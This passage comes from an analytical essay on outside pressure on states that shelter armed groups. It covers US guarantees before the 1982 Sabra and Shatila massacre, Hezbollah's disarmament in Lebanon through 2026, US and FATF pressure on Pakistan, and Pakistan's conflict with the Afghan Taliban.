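The fighters were leaving their families in the camps. In *The United States Was Responsible for the 1982 Massacre of Palestinians* (The Nation), the historian Rashid Khalidi, who lived through the siege, quotes memos in which Habib gave American assurances about "the safety of…the camps" on 4 August and reaffirmed them two days later. Under the final plan, the American and Lebanese governments guaranteed the safety of law-abiding Palestinian civilians. But the American guarantee rested on assurances from Israel and the leaders of certain Lebanese groups, none of whom the United States controlled, and the Lebanese guarantee rested on assurances from armed groups. According to Khalidi, the PLO had asked for multilateral guarantees and a long-term international force, and Habib refused both.

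The schedule allowed the multinational force to stay until late September, but the American marines left on 10 September and the French and Italians followed within days. On 14 September a bomb killed Bashir Gemayel, Pierre's son, whom parliament had just elected president with Israeli support. Israeli troops then occupied West Beirut. Sharon and other officials met commanders of the Phalange, the Gemayels' militia, and decided to send its men into the Sabra and Shatila camps. According to MERIP, Mossad officers knew that the Phalangists would take any opportunity to massacre Palestinians. Between 16 and 18 September the militiamen killed civilians in the camps while Israeli flares lit the alleys. The historian Seth Anziska's *A Preventable Massacre* puts the dead at at least 800, the historian Bayan al-Hout counts more than 1,300, and The Jerusalem Post's *New documents shed light on 1982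 Sabra Shatila massacres* gives a range from 762 to 3,500.

While the killing continued on the 17th, the American envoy Morris Draper met Sharon in Jerusalem and asked for an Israeli withdrawal from West Beirut. Sharon claimed that thousands of terrorists were still there and said, "So we'll kill them." Draper told him that Israel should not have entered, but by Khalidi's account he did not object to those words or challenge the number. An Israeli commission of inquiry later found Sharon personally responsible and recommended his dismissal. Khalidi also holds the Reagan administration directly responsible, because it had put its guarantee in writing. The State Department's volume of documents on Lebanon from September 1982, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XVIII, Part 2*, is still awaiting clearance, so the record of what Washington knew is incomplete.

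Pauly's point about spoilers fits this case closely. The PLO's compliance was also irreversible, because once its fighters had sailed it could not punish a broken promise. A longer deployment might have prevented the massacre, although 800 Americans with orders not to fight would have offered little protection. Armed groups in Lebanon have had this example to consider ever since when their opponents ask them to trust outside guarantees.

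### Hezbollah and the same weak host

Hezbollah, a Shi'ite movement, grew up with Iranian help during the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon. Unlike the PLO, Hezbollah is made up of Lebanese citizens and sits in parliament, so Israel has demanded that Lebanon restrain or disarm it. Lebanon had already agreed to do so in the Taif accord of 1989, which led to the end of the civil war and required all militias to dissolve and surrender their weapons. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* notes that the accord contains no exemption for Hezbollah. But Syria, which dominated Lebanon until 2005, let Hezbollah keep its arms to fight the occupation.

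In July 1993 Israel shelled and bombed southern Lebanon for a week, hoping that the flight of refugees would force the Lebanese government to act. Some 300,000 people fled north. In April 1996 it did the same for 16 days, and also bombed power stations near Beirut and shelled a United Nations compound at Qana, killing about a hundred civilians sheltering there. Each operation ended with an understanding, written down only in 1996, that each side would spare the other's civilians. Hezbollah remained free to attack Israeli soldiers in the occupied zone, and the United States negotiated chiefly through Damascus. Israel left the south in 2000 with Hezbollah still armed.

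The 34-day war of 2006 ended with Security Council Resolution 1701, which barred armed groups from the area between the border and the Litani and sent the Lebanese army there alongside a larger UNIFIL. Hezbollah rebuilt its arsenal anyway. In 2022 it threatened Israel's gas production during a dispute over the two countries' maritime boundary, and Israel gave up the whole contested area, although an earlier American proposal would have left it 45 per cent. In *Hezbollah’s Coercion and the Israel-Lebanon Maritime Deal*, Sobelman considers the threats a compelling factor in that decision.

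Iran's role is another reason why strikes on Lebanon achieved little, since bombing a power station near Beirut does not damage Iran's own infrastructure. Speaking to the political scientist Stacie Goddard, Atzili called the arrangement "quadratic coercion", because Israel punishes Lebanon for the actions of a group armed by a fourth party, Iran.

### Disarmament since 2024

Hezbollah began firing on Israel in October 2023 in support of Hamas. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and much of its command, and a ceasefire followed on 27 November. The fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December cut Hezbollah's main land route from Iran. In August 2025 Lebanon's government, under President Joseph Aoun and Prime Minister Nawaf Salam, decided that only the state should hold weapons. By January 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*,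 the army said it had largely completed the first phase of disarmament, south of the Litani, although it could not reach some sites.

On 2 March 2026, two days after a war with Iran began, Hezbollah fired at Israel again. The Lebanese government demanded the same day that the group end its military activities. In April, New Lines Magazine's *Does Israel Prefer Weak Neighbors?* reported that Israel's response had displaced more than a million people and destroyed at least eight bridges over the Litani. By late June, Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon's deal with Israel requires Hezbollah to disarm. That might be difficult* (2026).

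Lebanon and Israel agreed to a ceasefire in April, renewed it twice, and on 26 June signed an American-brokered framework linking Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. The framework relies on "pilot zones" in the south, where Hezbollah is to disarm, Israeli troops are to leave and the Lebanese army is to take over. Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, rejected the deal. Two days after the signing, Israel blew up a tunnel in the south and Lebanese state media reported further strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel detonates tunnel, strikes south Lebanon* (2026).

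Verification has been particularly difficult. In August the two governments agreed on a shortlist of countries whose troops might check the disarmament, but *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (Gebeily 2026) reported that Israel and the United States had vetoed France. During military talks in Florida in October, Israel accused Lebanon of failing to dismantle Hezbollah's infrastructure, according to *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament* (Ben Ari 2026). Israel also reportedly wanted to help supervise the removal of weapons, which Lebanon refused (Ben Ari 2026). In mid-November, a Washington Institute assessment cited by Eurasia Review found that nobody had formally certified any of the first pilot zones.

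UNIFIL's mandate ends at the end of 2026, and Washington does not want to extend it. The American envoy Mike Waltz went to Beirut in November and urged Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily", according to *No country can have 2 armies* (2026) on Ya Libnan, a site hostile to Hezbollah. Later that month the site carried reports that the group had recovered half of its capabilities, but it named no source for the figure. Salam said negotiations were suspended because of the Israeli elections but "have not collapsed", according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit south Lebanon ahead of talks*. At the beginning of December, Magid (2026) reported a new round of military talks in *Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week*. Israel still says Beirut is doing too little, and Beirut says Israeli operations undermine its efforts. Israel intends to stay until Hezbollah disarms, and Hezbollah vows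 to fight until Israel leaves, so the Lebanese government can't give either side the assurance it wants.

### Strengthen the host, or weaken the group?

One response to this record is to help hosts that are too weak to act. Habib recommended this in his cable of August 1982, proposing an American programme to train and equip the Lebanese army, which he called relatively cheap. New Lines Magazine quotes several analysts who think that Israel's attacks on Lebanese infrastructure weaken the Lebanese state instead. Dania Koleilat Khatib, a columnist, said that some Lebanese had turned against Hezbollah for starting the war, but that more had concluded the state was impotent and the "resistance" was their only choice. Safieddine (2026), in *Disarming Hezbollah Can Only Succeed as a Domestic Process*, argues that military means alone are unlikely to succeed or bring lasting stability.

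Lebanon's government had been obliged to disarm Hezbollah since 1989 but only decided to do it in 2025, nine months after Israel had battered the group. In May 2008 an earlier cabinet tried a much smaller step, moving to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network, and Hezbollah's fighters seized much of West Beirut until the ministers backed down. Strengthening the army alone had also failed. American officers trained and equipped it after 1982, but in February 1984 it broke apart in Beirut when many Shi'ite soldiers refused to fight Shi'ite militiamen.

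The timing supports the reply, although Assad's fall and the election of a new president in January 2025 also made the decision easier. But the reply justifies strikes on Hezbollah, not on Lebanon. Weakening Hezbollah made it less risky for the government to confront the group, but destroying bridges also damaged the government's standing. The advantage is temporary unless someone uses it. Israel removed most of the PLO's force from Beirut in 1982, but the Lebanese state did not take control of the ground, and within a few years Hezbollah was established there. The Lebanese army's one substantial success so far, south of the Litani in January 2026, came where Hezbollah had lost most and where UNIFIL could help. Hezbollah's forces in the rest of the country remain outside the army's control.

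## Why did pressure on Pakistan end some sanctuaries and leave others?

Pakistan's army, unlike Lebanon's, could reach most of the armed groups in its country. After September 2001 it suffered heavy losses fighting some of them and sheltered others, while the United States threatened Pakistan, paid it and fired missiles into its border districts. Since the host and the main coercer stayed the same, the outcomes differed mostly because of differences among the groups and in what the United States asked Pakistan to do about each.

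### The seven demands of September 2001

On 12 September 2001 Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, met General Mahmoud Ahmed, who was visiting Washington. Mahmoud headed Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main spy agency, and Pakistan was the chief backer of the Taliban government in Afghanistan. According to cables in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011), Armitage called it "a black-and-white choice, with no grey". The next day he gave Mahmoud seven demands:

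1. Stop al-Qaeda operatives at the border, intercept arms shipments and end all logistical support for bin Laden.
2. Give the United States blanket overflight and landing rights.
3. Give American and allied personnel access to ports, airbases and places along the border.
4. Provide intelligence immediately.
5. Keep condemning the attacks in public.
6. Cut off fuel, supplies and recruits going to the Taliban.
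7. Break relations with the Taliban and help destroy bin Laden, if the evidence implicated him and the Taliban went on sheltering him.

President Pervez Musharraf accepted all seven demands on 14 September, after meeting his military commanders. He said he attached no conditions, but asked whether the Americans meant to strike the Taliban as well as bin Laden and told them that Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul. The Pakistani magazine Newsline (2003) reports that he consulted no political leaders and informed his cabinet almost three days after Mahmoud had agreed.

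Musharraf explained himself on television on 19 September, calling the situation Pakistan's worst crisis since its 1971 war with India, in which it lost its eastern half (PBS 2001). In the text published by MEMRI, he said a wrong decision would harm Pakistan's sovereignty, its economy, its nuclear weapons and missiles, and its cause in Kashmir, which India also claims. He said India had already promised the Americans full cooperation and wanted Pakistan declared a terrorist state. He also said he was concerned about the Taliban and had tried to spare them sanctions.

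Musharraf later claimed that the Americans had threatened to bomb Pakistan back to the Stone Age, which Armitage denied. In his memoir he wrote that he had concluded Pakistan could not withstand a war with the United States. Whatever Armitage said, the timing is strong evidence that American pressure forced Musharraf to act. President Clinton had privately asked him in 2000 for help in capturing bin Laden and got little, but after the ultimatum he gave way within two days. Inducements followed quickly. According to a November 2001 cable published by the National Security Archive (2010), Washington had lifted its sanctions and raised planned aid from about $75 million to well over $1 billion.

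The demands required Pakistan to stop al-Qaeda's operatives at the border but not to turn back Taliban leaders, who were still ruling Afghanistan and needed no refuge. By the end of the year the Taliban had lost power and many of their leaders were in Pakistan. The Cato Institute's *Double Game*, a study of Pakistan's support for militants, says that Musharraf authorised the rescue of key Taliban members and let them resettle. Sheltering them went against the spirit of his promise to end support for the Taliban, but the ultimatum had set no deadline for ending that support and no test of whether it had ended.

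### Whom Pakistan caught, fought and sheltered

Pakistani officers, usually working with the CIA, caught several of al-Qaeda's most important men in Pakistani cities: Abu Zubaydah in March 2002, Ramzi bin al-Shibh that September and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, in March 2003. Musharraf wrote in 2006 that Pakistan had captured 689 al-Qaeda suspects and handed 369 to the United States, earning millions of dollars in bounties. American pressure and money probably explain the early arrests, because al-Qaeda was not yet attacking Musharraf. He had his own reasons to act after bombers tried twice to kill him in December 2003.

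Bin Laden lived with his family in Abbottabad, a garrison town, until American commandos killed him there on 2 May 2011. A Pakistani commission blamed the government and the army for incompetence, and the Cato Institute interprets its findings as blaming them for complicity too. Nobody has published proof that the army's leaders knew where he was.

Pakistan's army fought the Pakistani Taliban, a coalition formed in 2007, because the coalition was attacking Pakistan. By 2018, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Pakistan was claiming that terrorist attacks had killed over 60,000 people and done $126 billion in damage since it joined the American campaign. The United States had pressed for years for an offensive in North Waziristan, the tribal district where the Haqqani network had its base, but the army launched one only in June 2014, a week after gunmen attacked Karachi airport. The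 attack therefore explains the timing better than American pressure does.

The offensive also hurt the Haqqanis less than it hurt Pakistan's own enemies. That November, an American general in Afghanistan said it had disrupted the Haqqanis' attacks on Kabul. But in Brookings' *Explaining Pakistan's self-defeating Afghanistan policy*, the political scientist Khalid Homayun Nadiri found no clear evidence that the army was determined to target militants who had not turned against Pakistan. By the following spring, Haqqani fighters were reportedly returning with the ISI's support.

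The evidence that Pakistan sheltered the Afghan Taliban built up over many years. A State Department paper from December 2005 noted that some Taliban leaders operated "with relative impunity" in Pakistani cities and might still have help from the ISI's lower ranks. Two months later Ronald Neumann, the American ambassador in Kabul, said the insurgency was growing stronger largely because it had spent four years reorganising in a sanctuary. According to the National Security Archive (2007), Musharraf acknowledged in August 2007 that Afghan militants had support from Pakistani soil, though he placed them in the lawless border areas.

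Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, went much further before a Senate committee on 22 September 2011. In his written statement, published by Outlook India, he said that the Haqqani network and the Quetta Shura, the Afghan Taliban's leadership council, "operate from Pakistan with impunity", and he called the Haqqanis "a strategic arm" of the ISI. According to RFE/RL, he also told the senators that the ISI had supported the network's attack on the American embassy in Kabul and its truck bombing of a NATO outpost that month. The truck bomb killed five Afghans and injured 77 American soldiers. Pakistani officials denied the charge, and some American officials said within days that Mullen had overstated the ISI's control. He told an interviewer he would not change "a word", according to ABC News' *Mullen Stands by His Pakistan Comments* (2011).

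Pakistan usually argued that it could not do more, and in the tribal areas this was partly true. In 2002 a Pakistani military official told an American diplomat that the tribes had let the army in while they were awed by American firepower, but that the army had ignored local sensitivities and the opportunity had passed. American diplomats who visited Waziristan in January 2005 judged that the officials there were committed to a very hard task.

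The defence is much weaker for Taliban leaders in Quetta and Karachi. In February 2010 Pakistani and American agents arrested the Taliban's deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, in Karachi. In 2016 Sartaj Aziz, the prime minister's foreign affairs adviser, said publicly that Taliban leaders and their families lived in Pakistan and that this gave the government some influence over them. According to Brookings, Musharraf had by then confirmed that accommodating the Taliban was a deliberate strategy to destabilise Afghanistan.

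Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues explain in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* why a host's claim of weakness can protect it for years. If coercers punish sponsors and help weak hosts, a sponsor gains by posing as a weak host. In their model, coercers therefore judge the claim by the host's strength. A very weak state is probably telling the truth and a strong one is too costly to punish, so sanctions fall mostly on states in between, such as Pakistan and Syria. The evidence on Pakistan was also mixed. Thousands of its soldiers were dying in the tribal areas, while leaked American documents indicated that the ISI was smuggling fighters over the border.

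### Why the Afghan Taliban were worth keeping

India pledged about $2 billion in aid to the governments that replaced the Taliban and trained their officials and soldiers. Pakistani generals feared a hostile neighbour on each side. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), they still believed in 2021 that Afghanistan's intelligence service was working with India to stir up separatists inside Pakistan. Expelling the Taliban would have deprived the generals of their main means of influence in Kabul. In the terms of Fraiman's theory, Pakistan's foreign policy loss from complying was large and did not shrink the way Syria's had by 1998.

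Pakistan also had much to lose at home by dropping the Taliban. In March 2000 a source told the American embassy that it could not do so for fear of rebellion among the Pashtuns, who live on both sides of the border. Nadiri, in *Old Habits, New Consequences*, thinks that India alone can't explain the policy, because few states keep using proxies while related groups attack them at home. He also points to the army's control of foreign policy, its old links with Islamist networks, Pakistan's long quarrel with Afghanistan, and the violence itself, which made the government more reluctant to confront militants in general. These factors were all present throughout, so their effects are hard to separate.

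### Thirty-four billion dollars

The United States pressured Pakistan mainly through money. The Congressional Research Service's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) lists $34.2 billion in aid and reimbursements for fiscal years 2002 to 2018, including $11.3 billion in economic aid and $8.3 billion in security aid. The largest item, $14.6 billion, was Coalition Support Funds, which repaid Pakistan for helping American operations and were not technically aid.

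In July 2011, two months after the bin Laden raid, the Obama administration suspended $800 million in security assistance. The attack on the US embassy in Kabul followed in September. Congress then required the administration to certify that Pakistan was acting against the Haqqani network before paying part of the reimbursements, and barred it from waiving this condition. The administration issued no certificate for 2015 to 2018.

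| Fiscal year | Authorised | Tied to the Haqqani certificate | Paid by March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,000 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| 2016 | $900 million | $350 million | $550 million |
| 2017 | $900 million | $400 million | nothing |
| 2018 | $700 million | $350 million | nothing |

In 2015 and 2016 Pakistan gave up $650 million, the portion of its funding tied to the Haqqanis, and received the rest. That sum is a rough minimum for what the sanctuary was worth to it. Pakistan may also have hoped that Washington would relent, as it had before.

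The Trump administration withheld nearly all security aid to Pakistan. In August 2017 it blocked $255 million for arms purchases. On New Year's Day 2018 Trump accused Pakistan of "nothing but lies & deceit", and three days later his administration suspended security assistance, nearly $900 million of it by CSIS's count. The Pentagon demanded that Taliban and Haqqani leaders no longer find safe haven in Pakistan or operate from it (Ferdinando 2018, *Pentagon Spokesman*). Pakistan responded by no longer sharing the intelligence it gathered from informants on the ground. In September the Pentagon permanently cancelled $300 million in aid.

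The suspended $900 million was about 0.3 per cent of Pakistan's economy of nearly $300 billion. Moeed Yusuf of USIP, an institute funded by Congress, pointed out that such sums gave little leverage over an economy of that size. Pakistan did free Baradar in October 2018, and he went on to lead the Taliban's talks with the United States. His release helped Washington but also suited Pakistan, which had always wanted a settlement that brought the Taliban into government. The Taliban leaders kept their sanctuary until they retook Kabul in August 2021, which Pakistani leaders welcomed, according to War on the Rocks.

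### When aid rewards the host for failing

American military aid may also have made the problem worse. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) models such aid as a game between a donor, a host and a terrorist group. The donor first decides how much aid to give. The host then negotiates with the group, defends itself or attacks. If the host defeats the group, the aid ends, so a host that values the aid does enough to survive but avoids defeating the group. The aid creates what economists call moral hazard by weakening the host's incentive to remove the problem it is meant to solve.

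In this model, the donor may rationally keep paying a host that contains the terrorists without disarming them, because the aid keeps the host from making a deal that would give them a share of power.

Moral hazard changes the inequality given earlier for when a host complies. There, B was an inducement that the host collected for complying. Aid that stops when the group is gone is a loss from complying, so if A is the value of that aid, the condition becomes

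**D + F + A < (p − q)L**

In the earlier invented example, D + F was 30 and the avoidable harm, (p − q)L, was 50. If the host also receives 25 in aid for as long as the group survives, removing the group means a loss of 55. That is more than the 50 it would avoid, so it refuses. Without the aid, the same threat would have worked. The coercing state can avoid this problem by paying for results, or by promising convincingly that aid will continue after the group is gone. Pakistanis had reason to doubt such a promise, because the United States had cut off aid in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In November 2001, American diplomats in Islamabad reported that people there still talked of having been deserted.

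Bapat tested the argument on terrorist groups active between 1997 and 2006 and estimated that American military aid to the host lengthened a group's survival by 59 per cent. The effect is hard to establish because donors send more aid to countries whose terrorist groups are already durable. He tried to correct for this by using the host's population and type of government to predict aid, but both may also affect how long groups last.

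Boutton (2015), in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, finds that American security aid was associated with more anti-American terrorism mainly where the recipient had a foreign rival or a dictator who relied on personal patronage. He contrasts Yemen with democratic Indonesia, which used American help to nearly eliminate its transnational terrorist threat. In his reading, Pakistan kept the Haqqanis as insurance because it feared facing India after the Americans lost interest.

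Aid to Pakistan fell from $2.2 billion in 2014 to $108 million in 2018, but the Afghan groups kept their sanctuary. If Pakistan had sheltered them mainly to keep aid coming, it should have lost interest as the aid shrank. Moral hazard probably encouraged delay in the early years, but the rivalry with India looks like the more lasting reason.

### Leverage in the other direction

The United States also depended on Pakistan. Much of the fuel and equipment for its troops in Afghanistan landed at Karachi and crossed Pakistan by truck. In November 2011, two months after Mullen's testimony, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post. Pakistan closed the routes until July 2012, when Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States was sorry. During the closure, supplies had to take longer routes through Central Asia, which the Pentagon estimated cost about $100 million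 more a month. Congress imposed a minor penalty by comparison, refusing to reimburse Pakistan for the months of the closure.

This dependence was greatest in 2011, when the United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan. By June 2018 it had 14,000, which may be one reason Trump could cut more deeply than Obama.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons also limited what the United States could threaten. Chesney (2011), in *Pakistan and Material Support for the Haqqani Network*, noted that treating Pakistan as an enemy might end its help with intelligence and supplies, and at worst replace a fairly friendly government with a much more hostile one. Pakistani leaders could see that Washington feared their government's collapse. After 2001 the Americans never again made a threat as frightening as the one that had worked, and smaller threats risked pushing Pakistan towards China and Saudi Arabia, which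 could replace some of the American arms.

### Drone strikes

From 2004 to 2018 the CIA carried out roughly 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, more than 100 of them in 2010. The strikes were mostly brute force, but they also put pressure on the government, because each one showed Pakistanis that foreigners were doing what their army would not or could not do.

American drone strikes had little effect on whom Pakistan sheltered. Pakistani officials condemned the strikes in public but often cooperated in private, especially when the targets were their own enemies, such as Baitullah Mehsud, the Pakistani Taliban leader killed in August 2009. According to Bapat and colleagues, information released by WikiLeaks indicated that Pakistan frequently warned al-Qaeda operatives of coming strikes. The strikes were confined almost entirely to the tribal areas, so they spared the cities where the Afghan Taliban's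 leaders lived. An exception in May 2016 killed the Afghan Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, on a road in Balochistan province. Pakistan protested, and the movement named a successor within days.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, had more success with Pakistan. It keeps a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. A listing carries no automatic penalty, but it can deter investors and creditors and make foreign banks wary, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. After a US-led campaign, the FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 with a 27-step plan, and added seven more steps in June 2021.

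Pakistan then arrested and convicted several men, all from Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. Police arrested its founder, Hafiz Saeed, in July 2019. A court sentenced him to five and a half years in February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, and another court added 31 years in April 2022. Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, whom India accuses of directing the Mumbai attack, received five years in January 2021. In June 2022 news emerged that a court had jailed Sajid Mir, another accused planner, who Pakistan had earlier claimed was dead. An FATF team then visited Pakistan to check its reforms, and in October 2022 the FATF (2022) ended its monitoring, which had involved two plans with 34 items in total.

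Pakistan faced other pressures during the FATF listing. India bombed it in February 2019, and it was negotiating an IMF loan that year. But the authorities had detained Saeed several times since 2001 and released him each time. This time the courts convicted him, and the convictions came around the time of FATF reviews, so the listing was probably the main cause.

The FATF avoided several problems that weakened American pressure. It published a list of what Pakistan had to do and checked each item, and Pakistan knew the monitoring would stop once it had finished the list. The FATF applied the same rules to many other countries, which made compliance less humiliating than yielding to India or Washington. Its demands were also narrower. The courts convicted the men of financing terrorism, but nobody in Pakistan has been convicted of the Mumbai killings. Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed,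 another group that fights Indian rule in Kashmir, escaped arrest, and officials said he was probably in Afghanistan. In August 2020 Pakistan also ordered banks to freeze the assets of Taliban and Haqqani leaders, but they kept their refuge.

### India's attempts, 2001 to 2025

India has tried several ways to force Pakistan to act against Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. After gunmen attacked its parliament on 13 December 2001, India sent about half a million troops to the border and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 fugitives and stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir. In January 2002 Musharraf banned both groups and police detained about 2,000 people, but he handed over none of the 20 fugitives. In May gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Indian Kashmir, many of them soldiers' relatives, and war again seemed close. Armitage flew to Islamabad and obtained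 a promise to end the crossings permanently. India began withdrawing its troops in October. By then Pakistan had released most of the detainees, and the groups were soon working under new names.

India's mobilisation worked partly through the United States, which wanted Pakistani troops on the Afghan border instead of facing India. Crossings fell after a ceasefire in Kashmir in November 2003, but India was also building a fence there and the two governments were starting talks. The mobilisation partly explains the bans, but it explains much less of the later calm.

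India did not use force after the Mumbai attack of 2008. Pakistan arrested Lakhvi and admitted that part of the plot had been planned on its soil, but his trial stalled and he left prison on bail in April 2015. In September 2016, after militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, India announced that its commandos had raided launching points across the line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so it had no reason to retaliate or concede anything.

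In February 2019 a suicide bomber from Jaish-e-Mohammed killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and Indian aircraft bombed what India called the group's training camp at Balakot. It was India's first air strike inside undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Pakistan responded with air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and returned the captured pilot. Within a week of the clash it had detained 44 members of banned groups, including relatives of Jaish-e-Mohammed's leader, Masood Azhar. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was already reviewing Pakistan's record on terrorist financing, so the Indian strikes were at most a partial cause of the detentions.

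India made the harshest attempt in 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir on 22 April. It suspended the treaty that shares the waters of the Indus, and on 7 May it struck nine sites, including the two groups' main centres at Bahawalpur and Muridke in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan denied any part in the killings, offered to join a neutral investigation and struck Indian bases. A ceasefire ended the fighting on 10 May, but Pakistan announced no crackdown like those of 2002 and 2019. The strikes had raised the standing of Pakistan's army, the institution India most wanted to weaken, and on 20 May the government promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal.

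Pearlman and Atzili attribute the failures of 2001 and 2008 to a weak regime, in which intelligence officers kept helping groups that the government had banned. An article in South Asian Voices supports this explanation with a case from the 1980s, when pressure succeeded. Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, was aiding Sikh separatists in India, and Indian intelligence set up two teams for covert attacks inside Pakistan. General Zia-ul-Haq had firm control of the country and could deliver an agreement.

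That explanation fits 2008 better than 2001, when Musharraf was both president and army chief. The Cato Institute also finds Pakistan's civilian institutions much closer to the army on this policy than Americans assume. The 1980s agreement also differed in the assurance it offered Pakistan. The heads of the two intelligence services each promised to stop covert attacks, so India would end its attacks in return for Pakistan ending its own.

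## Is Pakistan's pressure on the Afghan Taliban working?

Pakistan sheltered the Afghan Taliban's leaders for twenty years. After the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, Pakistan pressed them to act against the Pakistani Taliban (Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan, or TTP), who attack Pakistan from Afghan soil. It has tried talks, deportations, air strikes and a closed border. By late November 2026 Kabul had taken some steps against the TTP, but Pakistani officials did not trust these steps, and the group was far more active than in 2022.

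### How the two Talibans are connected

The TTP is separate from the Afghan Taliban and fights the Pakistani state, on which it wants to impose its own version of Islamic law. But its founders included Pashtun tribesmen who had fought beside the Afghan Taliban and sheltered members fleeing the Americans after 2001, and its leaders pledge allegiance to the Afghan Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada. When the Afghan Taliban captured Afghanistan's prisons in 2021, hundreds of TTP members walked free.

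The best public estimates of the TTP's size come from the UN's Monitoring Team, a panel of experts that reports to the Security Council on sanctions against the Taliban, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Its fifteenth report on the Taliban, from July 2024, put the TTP at 6,000 to 6,500 fighters and called it the largest terrorist group in Afghanistan, according to Daily Excelsior's *Continued Taliban tolerance of terrorist groups sets conditions for terrorism*. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), from a parallel series on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, used information up to 15 December 2025 and gave a conservative estimate of around 6,000, according to Dawn's *TTP may morph into 'extra-regional threat'*. These figures are too rough to show whether the group shrank in between.

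According to Dawn, the monitors also say the Afghan Taliban give the TTP guesthouses in Kabul for senior leaders, movement passes, weapons permits and logistical help. Dawn's *Kabul's claim of denying militants safe haven called into question* reports their most specific claim, that the family of the TTP's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, receives three million afghanis (about $43,000) a month. That claim is the weakest because it comes from one unnamed government.

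The team depends heavily on information from governments, including Pakistan's. Pakistan's ambassador to the UN chaired the committee that received the UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), though he did not write it. But some of the monitors also went to Kabul and met Taliban officials. They concluded that Kabul's denials were "not credible", citing consistent reports from a wide range of states. The TTP's presence is therefore well established, but how much help it gets is less certain.

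### From mediation to open war

Pakistan first asked the new Afghan government to mediate. In late 2021, and again from mid-2022, the TTP observed ceasefires while its representatives met Pakistani officials and tribal elders in Afghanistan. The TTP ended the second ceasefire in November 2022 and told its fighters to attack across Pakistan. Mediating between the two sides made it easier for the Afghan government to claim later that the TTP was not its responsibility.

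Besides applying pressure, Pakistan lobbied for international economic support for the Taliban and gave them intelligence on militant camps, according to *Taliban's double game* (Hussain, 2026), a Pakistani magazine article. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar said in October 2026 that such overtures had brought no meaningful progress on security.

In October 2023 Pakistan began arresting and deporting Afghans who lacked residence papers. Its caretaker prime minister, Anwaar-ul-Haq Kakar, publicly linked the campaign to the Taliban's failure to act against the TTP, so it was at least partly an attempt to coerce the Taliban. Pakistan later extended the campaign to holders of Afghan Citizen Cards, which it had issued itself, and in July 2026 the interior ministry ordered the arrest of all Afghans without valid visas, according to Khaama Press' *Pakistan Arrests 13 Afghan Nationals in Rawalpindi* (2026).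 The UN's deputy envoy told the Security Council in September that about 6.5 million Afghans have returned since 2023 (ABC Color's *La ONU alerta de que las políticas talibanas socavan la estabilidad* (2026)). That total includes Afghans returning from Iran, which had its own reasons for deporting them.

Kabul blamed Pakistan for air strikes in eastern Afghanistan that began in April 2022 and recurred in 2024. The fighting grew much worse in October 2025. The Taliban also blamed Pakistan for explosions in Kabul on 9 October, after which Afghan forces attacked Pakistani border posts and Pakistan responded with artillery and aircraft. The clashes killed dozens on both sides before Pakistan shut the border, according to Arab News' *UN report says Pakistani Taliban getting Afghan support, could pose extra-regional threat*.

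Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire in Doha on 19 October. Later that month in Istanbul, the two governments agreed to extend it and work out how to monitor it. The talks broke down on 7 November. Pakistani ministers said the Afghan delegates would not put their commitments on the TTP in writing, while the Afghans said they could not take responsibility for security inside Pakistan. The talks therefore failed at the monitoring stage, which Schultz considers decisive.

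In February 2026 Pakistan bombed targets in Afghanistan, Afghan forces raided Pakistan in retaliation, and Islamabad declared "open war". The deadliest attack came in March, when a Pakistani air strike hit a drug treatment centre in Kabul and killed hundreds of civilians, according to *UN says nearly 500 Afghan civilians have been killed in Pakistan-Afghanistan fighting* (Becatoros, 2026). Pakistan denies targeting civilians. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, reports in *At Least 10 Killed in Airstrikes on Afghanistan* that almost three months of relative calm followed strikes on three provinces on 28 June, and that Pakistan resumed bombing on 21 September. An editor at Dawn told VOA that China, Turkey and Qatar had all tried to restart negotiations without result, that the borders were closed and that trade was non-existent (*Pakistan defends attacks on Afghanistan, denies civilian casualties*,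 2026).

### What the pressure has cost

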